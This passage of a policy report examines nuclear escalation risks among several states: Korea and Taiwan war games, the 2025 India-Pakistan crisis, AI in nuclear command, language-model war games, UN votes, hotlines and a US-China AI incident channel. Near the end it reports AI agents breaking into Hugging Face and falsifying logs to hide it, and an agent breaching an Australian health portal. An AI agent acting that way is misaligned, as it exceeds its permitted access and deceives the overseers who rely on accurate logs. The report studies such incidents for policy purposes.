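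Garlauskas and colleagues conclude that the United States might be unable to deter either China or North Korea while fighting the other. Forces sent to deal with one could easily look like a threat to the other, and American pressure could push the two closer together. The players representing North Korea tended to threaten nuclear use early, while those representing China preferred to widen the war through cyberattacks, operations in space and strikes on new areas.

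We can't estimate from the exercises how likely any of this is, because the organisers chose scenarios that would probably produce two confrontations at once and played each only once or twice. Still, the North Korean players made moves that the designers hadn't expected, so the script did not determine everything. The exercises also left out Russia, which is a more serious gap now that Russia and North Korea have a defence treaty. None of the main moves depended on AI, so the exercises provide little evidence about its effects. A later section covers war games in which language models made the decisions.

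*Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) describes a third, later exercise. Over three days, more than 100 people from seven countries played out a conflict set in 2032, in which North Korea attacked with a different type of nuclear weapon in each of four turns. Because the organisers had planned for repeated nuclear attacks, the exercise shows how governments might respond to them but provides little evidence of how likely they are. The exercise and earlier workshops suggested that even one small explosion could distract the Americans and their allies enough for North Korea to take the initiative.

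In *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, Keay and Peters (2026) describe a two-sided Heritage Foundation exercise that introduced nuclear weapons three weeks into a war between the United States and China. They found that China's advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons limited American options, and that rough parity would cancel the advantage. That remedy is less simple if North Korea is also involved, because the weapons the United States sent to match China's could also threaten Pyongyang.

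Other exercises have added Russia. Szatkowski and Manea (2025) examined how European governments might handle a Taiwan crisis and Russian coercion in Europe at the same time. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a game in Seoul in which 50 players faced Chinese and Russian pressure on Taiwan and on NATO and EU countries. The game's central premise was that a Taiwan crisis would spread beyond Taiwan, so its outcome isn't evidence that one would.

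How the United States should respond is also unclear. Garlauskas and colleagues want it to reorganise its commands so that it can fight in both places. The Defense Post's *The US Can’t Fight Two Wars in East Asia* replies that Washington should set priorities and plan for one conflict. That may be a more realistic view of what American forces can do, but if North Korea knew that Washington would put Taiwan first, it would also know that its best chance to act was during a war over Taiwan.

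### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought each other in May 2025, with China and the United States in supporting roles. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting.

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism, including two in the Pakistani heartland of Punjab, but avoided military targets. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft within hours.

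That night Pakistan seems to have sent drones against 15 places in India, although its military denied it. India hit Pakistani air defences the next morning and described this as a response in kind. Because of the denial, the Pakistani public saw India's strike as new and unprovoked. Both countries repeated the pattern the following night.

On 8 May the American vice president, JD Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what CNN described as alarming intelligence, he phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. By CNN's timeline, this was before the heaviest night of fighting, so something earlier must have worried American officials. Clary thinks they may have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Such changes had drawn the United States into earlier crises, and there is evidence that Pakistan had sometimes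 made them mainly so that the United States would notice.

During the night of 9–10 May, Pakistan used larger drones and short-range ballistic missiles, while India struck at least 11 sites. At about 1.45 am, Pakistan's military spokesman claimed that Indian missiles had landed on India's own territory. Clary found no evidence for this claim. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its missile attack, or it may have misread signs of the Indian strikes that began soon afterwards.

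One of those strikes hit the Nur Khan airbase, just over a mile from the military body that plans for the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Clary found no sign that India was targeting nuclear facilities, but he told BusinessWorld that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended.

Early that morning, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal. Three hours later, the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. Around the same time, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke by phone with Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. The announcement may have prompted the call. Indian and Pakistani officers agreed on a ceasefire over their military hotline that afternoon. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died in the conflict.

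India and Pakistan still disagree about much of this. In the table, Pakistan's account of the Pahalgam attack comes from BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), and India's later admission of aircraft losses comes from The Wire. The rest of the table is from Clary.

| Dispute | India's account | Pakistan's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pahalgam attack | Pakistan was responsible | A false-flag operation | India published little evidence, but most governments accepted its conclusion |
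| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | Some | Six | Supports up to four |
| Drone attacks on India, 7–9 May | Several hundred | None | Videos clearly show Indian air defences firing on both nights |
| Damage to India on 10 May | Limited, at four sites | Major, at 15 airbases | No clear sign of serious damage in public images |

False reports made this harder to follow. The most dangerous rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied it, and at least one of the videos offered as proof came from another conflict. Clary doesn't attribute any of the disinformation to AI. AI-generated video could make such a rumour more convincing, but old footage was enough to spread this one.

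#### What China and the United States did

Pakistan used Chinese aircraft, missiles and air defences in its four-day war with India in 2025. In May 2026 two Chinese engineers told state television that they had supported the aircraft on site during the fighting, according to Hindustan Times' *China admits supporting Pakistan during four-day war with India in 2025* (2026).

The claim that China also passed on intelligence is much less certain. Arab News' *China helped Pakistan with ‘live inputs’ in conflict with India* (2025) quotes the Indian army's deputy chief, Rahul Singh, as saying that Pakistan received live information on important Indian positions. He based this on talks between the two militaries, in which Pakistani officers had mentioned the readiness of a particular Indian weapon. Dawn's *Army chief, Beijing rebuff India’s claim of military support* (2025) reports that Pakistan's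 army chief, Asim Munir, called the claim a "shoddy attempt" to belittle Pakistan's forces, and that China's foreign ministry said its cooperation with Pakistan was not aimed at any third party.

India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, has since told The Wire that the claim is speculation. He didn't rule it out, because China could have sent targeting data over secure links without India knowing. In November 2026, Business Standard's *Why China's space link with Pakistan matters to India* still reported only that China "could have" provided satellite information in real time.

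Some people also suspect China of involvement in the original attack. IANS's *China's role in conflicts across globe raising uncomfortable questions* (2026) relays an opinion article about a Chinese satellite that passed over Pahalgam more often in the days before the killings. The article's author concedes that this does not establish Chinese involvement. As software makes it easier to search the movements of thousands of satellites, people will find more such coincidences, some of which will look like evidence.

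In another crisis with Pakistan, India's beliefs about Chinese help could matter as much as whether China was actually helping. If Indian commanders thought that Chinese satellites were guiding Pakistani missiles, they would have a reason to jam those satellites. China might then interpret the jamming as an attack on its own forces, even if it had given Pakistan no help.

American involvement reduced the danger, but accounts of it differ. Clary judges that the United States did more than any other outsider to end the fighting. India insists that the two militaries settled the matter themselves. It denies that it agreed to the wider talks Rubio announced or that Donald Trump's trade offers made a difference. China's foreign minister has claimed that Beijing mediated too.

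Mediation has its own risks. Clary compares the United States to an imperfect telephone, and suggests that Rubio may have presented the ceasefire to Pakistan as an Indian proposal. If each side believes the other asked to stop, each may expect the other to give way sooner next time. BASIC describes relying on outsiders as "outsourcing" control of escalation. This reliance could encourage either government to take more risks because it expects Washington to step in, although Vance's first response suggests that Washington might not.

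## AI in nuclear decisions and the promise of human control

In May 2025 JD Vance took about a day to change his mind about the fighting between India and Pakistan. A leader warned of incoming nuclear missiles would have minutes to decide how to respond. Most nuclear-armed states now say that a human will make that decision, but almost everything the leader knew about the attack would come from other people and machines, and AI could affect that information.

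### From warning to order

| Step | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Operators watch satellite and radar data for launches | Sort the signals and flag possible missiles |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, who launched it and where it is going | Combine sensor data with other intelligence and estimate probabilities |
| Advice | Commanders and advisers present options | Draft the options and predict how the enemy would respond |
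| Order | The leader decides and proves his identity | Trigger a launch without him |
| Execution | Crews check the order and fire | Choose communication routes and update targets |

Kristensen and Korda assume that AI has so far done only support work in nuclear command, but American plans go further. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a Pentagon programme to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), AI is central to how the programme would analyse incoming data, and one of the programme's five priorities is to include nuclear command. Officers could then depend on the same software in a conventional war and during a nuclear warning.

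The Soviet Union automated part of the process for ordering a nuclear launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how its Dead Hand system worked once someone had switched it on. Sensors for radiation, ground shocks and air pressure monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked for a working link to the country's leaders. If there was no link, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer still had to decide whether to launch, but he might have known little beyond what the system had inferred.

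Software can also mislead a leader who keeps full authority. Suppose a country's satellites give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never miss a real attack. During a crisis, the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 10,000. If the satellites report an attack, the chance that it is real is only about 9 percent. If radars that are just as reliable and fail independently report it too, the chance rises to 99 percent.

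If the same AI system processes both sets of data, the two reports may no longer be independent. Suppose a fault in this system makes the radars repeat one in ten of the satellites' false alarms. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real falls to about 50 percent. The leader still sees two confirmations and may not know that anything is wrong.

### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

People and older machines have made serious mistakes without AI. In 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Software could compare a warning with the sensor data in seconds. Schwartz and Horowitz cite researchers who argue that more accurate and timely warnings could give leaders more time to consider their response.

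If AI cut the satellites' false alarms to one day in 10,000, the chance that a satellite alarm was real would rise from 9 percent to about 50 percent. The government could expect fewer than one false alarm in ten years instead of three or four, which would give it fewer chances to make a fatal mistake.

It would be hard to show that the software was this good, because one error in 10,000 days is one in about 27 years. Engineers could test it on old sensor recordings, but none of these includes a large nuclear attack, so they would have to use simulations to test whether it would miss one. People can also draw on knowledge that isn't in the data. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

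Faster analysis doesn't necessarily give a leader more time either. Suppose AI reduces the time needed to assess a warning from ten minutes to four. An American president facing a 30-minute missile flight gains six minutes. But missiles can fly between India and Pakistan in less than ten minutes, so neither country could finish a ten-minute assessment and launch its own missiles before the attack arrived. If the assessment took only four minutes, a country might be able to launch in time, and its commanders might be tempted to plan to do so.

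More accurate sensors can't show why another country is preparing its forces. If the United States put its bombers on alert because of a false warning, Russian and Chinese systems would correctly detect the alert but not its cause. AI therefore looks more useful for checking alarms than for recommending how to respond to them.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the experiments on advice use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

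In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told.

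The table gives Payne's percentages as counts. Each model appears 14 times because it played 12 games against the other models and both sides of one game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

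Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose its only all-out war. The reported count of tactical weapon use may be too high. Payne ranks threatening strategic strikes above using tactical weapons, so a model that only made the threat seems to be counted as having used tactical weapons too.

Deadlines had a strong effect on GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical threshold in all eight appearances with a deadline and in one of six without. In several games it had built up a reputation for restraint, and its opponents were still predicting restraint when it attacked. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios.

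The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Payne suggests that their training may discourage giving in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. An adviser that never suggested a concession would not have proposed the deal that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Khrushchev withdrew his missiles and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

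Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and varied which country made the decision. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

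The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers to these scenarios. Almost all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese, so the developer's nationality doesn't explain the difference between them.

The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. The differences may partly reflect actual policy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But an American officer who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might get a forecast based more on the country's reputation than on the current crisis.

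The models also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 percent. If five staff officers asked DeepSeek the same question, some could easily bring back a recommendation to threaten nuclear war while others did not. Consistency did not guarantee caution, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

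GLM and Gemini also declined to cooperate with arms control agreements about 70 percent of the time, but the questions allowed only yes or no answers. When Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option in a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and always proposed conditional cooperation, as most governments would.

GPT-5.2's results in the two experiments look very different. It crossed the tactical threshold in 9 of 14 appearances in Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap is explained by the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2 percent chance of nuclear use per turn would give about a 28 percent chance of at least one use over 16 turns. The rest may come from the design of the games, in which a model's earlier threats had consequences and it could lose.

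Neither experiment had more than two states in any scenario, so a model could not blame the wrong country for an attack or frighten a third state with a signal meant for its opponent. Jensen and colleagues also left out present-day alliances so that they could swap one country for another. A 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues did simulate several invented countries. Most of the models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. These results are not enough to show whether a third state makes a model's advice more or less dangerous.

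These experiments can reveal faults in the tested models, such as unstable answers or a tendency to avoid concessions, but they don't measure how likely a government is to use nuclear weapons. A model doesn't risk losing cities, and no general or foreign minister challenges its choices. A ministry using a model would also supply its own instructions and classified documents, which could change the answers. Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, so we don't know whether people would have been more consistent.

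### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2024 statement covers only the decision, so it is much narrower than the 2022 promise, which includes the work of informing a leader.

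Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have accepted human control "in some form": the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5), India and Pakistan. Russia's position is less specific than those of the other P5 members. Its published nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but that provision sets no rule for the software that informs him.

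India has become more explicit about human control. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

Israel and North Korea are not among the seven. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise how it would decide to use them. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This may mean standing orders to officers rather than a computer that launches missiles, but either way the law calls for a strike without waiting for a leader's decision.

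#### The UN vote

In October 2025 Mexico and five other countries proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that all nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained. If that includes states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China, India and Pakistan abstained.

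| State | Position on human control | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint statements of 2022 and 2024 | Against |
| Russia | Accepted in some form | Against |
| China | Joint statement of 2024 | Abstained |
| France | Joint statement of 2022 | Against |
| United Kingdom | Joint statement of 2022 | Against |
| India | Humans should take the decision | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Accepted in some form | Abstained |
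| Israel | Not among the seven | Against |
| North Korea | Not among the seven; law calls for "automatic" retaliation | Against |

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader than the American and Chinese promise. It calls for human control and oversight of whole nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure it. The term "nuclear-weapon states" normally covers only the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the request to publish may not apply to the other four nuclear-armed states.

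On the same day, the United States and Russia also opposed a wider resolution on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that the wider resolution could lead to "a global governance regime". Britain and France did not vote against it, so their objection to the nuclear resolution was probably more specific. They may not want states without nuclear weapons to write rules for British and French command systems.

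The wider resolution led to the first meeting on military AI under UN auspices, an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members could have agreed on something firmer at their review conference, but it ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), and so without an agreed commitment on AI.

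At a meeting in December 2026, 75 members of a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under full human control. All nine stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

### How much the promise is worth

A president might have only six minutes to respond to a missile warning. If one AI system identified the missiles, another recommended a counterattack, and the president approved it, this would satisfy the US-Chinese statement because a human made the decision. The 2022 statement would also require human involvement in the warning and the advice, but one officer glancing at a screen might be enough. The UN resolution calls for oversight of the whole system without defining how much is enough.

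Even the Soviet Dead Hand system might pass the narrowest test of human control, since an officer in a bunker made the final choice. None of the promises would stop a country from using AI to find a rival's submarines or to choose targets in a conventional war. Either use could start a nuclear crisis, even if humans gave every order.

Other countries also can't easily check whether a government is keeping its promise. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors have relied on physical measurements. To enforce the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked identical from outside. They have no such way to measure how much software influences an officer's judgement. A government is also unlikely to open its command system to inspectors, and it could change the software after they left.

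The promise still has some value. It gives officers and officials a reason to reject a proposal for an automatic launch system, and it gave Washington and Beijing a point of agreement before their wider AI dialogue. It may also remove the temptation for a leader to give up control in order to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened NATO countries that considered helping. In all three samples, they found some evidence, though inconsistent, that threats backed by an automated system were more credible or effective than other explicit nuclear threats.

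Switching on a system like Dead Hand would be especially dangerous with nine nuclear-armed states. If Russia did so to frighten NATO, the system's sensors could detect a nuclear explosion in Russia but not identify who had caused it. The officer in the bunker might blame the United States for an attack by somebody else.

Governments could make the promise more useful by publishing what it requires, as the UN resolution urges. A state could say, for example, that officers must compare the original data from two kinds of sensor before a warning reaches the leader. Its rivals couldn't check whether the officers complied, but the officers would know what to do when the software reported an attack.

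## Hotlines, launch notices and AI incident warnings

A leader who doubts a warning of attack can also ask the other government what is happening. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for this in 1963, after some messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis took half a day to transmit and decode. The hotline carries text rather than voice, which gives both sides time to translate and think. Operators exchange test messages every hour to check that the line works and that someone is there to answer.

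### Who can reach whom

The table covers the seven hostile pairs counted earlier, plus the pair of Russia and China, which are partners but have many missiles within range of each other.

| Pair | Direct lines | Advance notice of missile launches |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Leaders' hotline (1963), risk reduction centres (1987), military lines | 1988 agreement; Hague Code |
| United States and China | Leaders' line, defence telephone link (2008) | No agreement |
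| United States and North Korea | No leaders' line; a UN Command telephone at the Korean border | None |
| Russia and Britain | Leaders' line since the 1960s | Hague Code |
| Russia and France | Leaders' line since the 1960s | Hague Code |
| India and Pakistan | Army hotline, foreign ministry line | 2005 agreement |
| India and China | Lines between border commanders | No agreement |
| Russia and China | Leaders' line, defence ministry line | 2009 agreement |

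North Korea has no publicly known dedicated crisis line with Britain, France, India or Israel. Israel and Pakistan, which have no diplomatic relations, have none either. Most of these pairs have little reason to fight each other. The most obvious gap is between the United States and North Korea, because the telephone at the Korean border connects officers who deal with the armistice and have no say over nuclear weapons.

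Launch notification means telling other states in advance about a missile test or space launch, so that their radar operators don't mistake it for an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range ballistic missile, with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. They exchange the notices through two risk reduction centres, government offices staffed around the clock. The agreement doesn't depend on New START, so it stayed in force when that treaty lapsed.

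India and Pakistan give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately, although the two armies had a working hotline.

The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002, is the only one of these arrangements with many members. Governments send their launch notices to a contact point in Vienna, which passes them to all the other members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India belong to it, but China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not.

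A launch notice also has to reach the people who watch for missiles. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the message never got to the Russian radar operators. They reported a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

### Why two-way lines can fail among three states

Suppose that at 10:00 Washington tells Beijing it is about to strike North Korean missile launchers. At 10:20 China puts its forces on alert and immediately informs Moscow. Washington's message to Moscow arrives at 10:40. The Russians hear first about a Chinese alert with no obvious cause, and then about an American strike that looks like a response to it. Every message is true, but their order makes China look as if it started the crisis.

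China could clear this up by forwarding the American message to Russia. But the United States may have sent it in confidence, and Russia could not check that China had passed it on unchanged. An intermediary can also add its own meaning to a message, as Marco Rubio may have done in May 2025 when he relayed the ceasefire proposal to Pakistan.

A hotline also depends on the other side answering. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the defence telephone link when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even in normal times, a call on the link requires 48 hours'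 notice. If each of the three lines between Washington, Moscow and Beijing had an 80 percent chance of being answered, all three would be answered only about half the time (0.8³).

Better equipment would not have helped in most of these cases. Silence can be a form of protest, and officials may not dare to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position. Chinese officials have also complained that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, an activity they want to stop.

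The US and Chinese militaries have been talking more since the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that officials met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication, after the two governments agreed to finish preparing a memorandum on it. Later that month, naval officers held their regular maritime safety talks in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Neither meeting led to a public commitment to answer calls during a crisis.

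### CATALINK, a shared line for all nine

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has proposed CATALINK, a single network connecting the nuclear-armed states. It is meant to let them talk even when a war has damaged ordinary communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the institute, urges the United States and China to develop a habit of talking.

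The basic concept is a simple terminal for short, encrypted text messages. Its hardware and software designs would be open so each government could inspect them. The messages would travel by several routes, such as satellite and radio, and devices in the network could relay them around a broken link. If five routes each had a 50 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one survived. The real chance would be lower, because a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could disrupt several routes at once.

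A shared system could also deal with some of the confusion in the example above. Washington could send Beijing and Moscow the same time-stamped, numbered message, so each would know what the other had been told and whether an earlier message was missing. A digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check, would show that nobody had altered the message. This matters more now that AI can imitate a leader's voice on the telephone. With a shared system, nine states would need nine terminals instead of 36 separate lines.

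Governments have reason to hesitate over CATALINK. An open design doesn't prove that the chip inside a particular terminal matches it, and an intelligence service that stole one state's signing key could deceive the other eight at once. Leaders may also be less willing to compromise when other governments can read their messages. Kennedy's secret offer on the missiles in Turkey, for example, would have been harder to make on a shared line. CATALINK would therefore work better alongside private lines than in place of them.

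States would also disagree about who should join the network. Israel could hardly join without admitting that it has nuclear weapons, and the United States might worry that giving North Korea a terminal would look like accepting its arsenal. A network without North Korea would be easier to agree on but would leave out the state with the fewest other ways to explain its actions.

### The AI incident channel

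An AI incident channel is a link that one government uses to warn another of a dangerous event involving an AI system. The general case for one, made in an article on Lawfare, is that prevention may fail and governments then need a way to contain the incident.

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi already seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency channel, and that the two sides agreed to follow up in Switzerland in 2024. But the Chinese delegation there dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as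 a trap. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the summit later that month, each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and said the next exchange would be in November.

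"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it respects the American wording, which does not mean that China has adopted it. The wording could matter if anyone read the term in its older, narrower sense of AI that far surpasses human intelligence, because a channel limited to such systems might have nothing to report today.

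The two governments also have different ambitions for the dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the United Nations at its centre, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. They can probably run a warning line without settling this disagreement, but opening it to other countries will be harder.

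#### What happened in November

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the plan in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The channel would let them alert each other to serious incidents. He said they were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

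Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it.

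The full dialogue was due a week later. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

### Who tells the government

A government can't warn other governments about an incident it hasn't heard of. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that several companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadline for reporting and doesn't require them to tell a regulator. The US government's main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

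The United States lacks a legal duty to report. China's problem is that no single office could both understand a report and act on it. Beijing has broad authority over its technology companies, but several ministries and agencies share supervision of AI, and many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records.

The attack on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models, shows how long this first step can take. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the site during a safety exercise. The agents used OpenAI's models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16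 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

For a week after the attack ended, even a strict reporting law would not have led OpenAI to identify itself. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had to decide how to respond before anyone in the US government knew that an American company's agents were involved. A useful rule would let a government send an incomplete early notice, or ask another government "Is this yours?" before it had proof.

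### What should trigger a notice

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies both tests to two real cases and two imagined ones. VOA also reports the second real case, in which Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

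| Case | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| Australian health portal | No, it happened in a third country | Unclear |
| An American agent shuts down a hospital in Shanghai (imagined) | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese agent enters an American missile-warning network and changes nothing (imagined) | Yes | No |

The harm test would not require a notice in the last case, even though that case is the most likely to start a nuclear crisis. American officers who found the intruder could not know that it had changed nothing, or that China had not sent it to prepare an attack. The access test would require a notice in this case, but also in a great many trivial ones. If agents caused 1,000 unauthorised entries a year, the office receiving the notices would get almost three a day and might soon stop reading them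 carefully.

A combined rule would probably work better. Governments could report any entry into certain kinds of system, such as military warning networks and hospitals, and report other entries only if they caused serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. She also distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. That distinction is important but hard to apply in the first hours after an incident, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident.

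#### How a third state would find out

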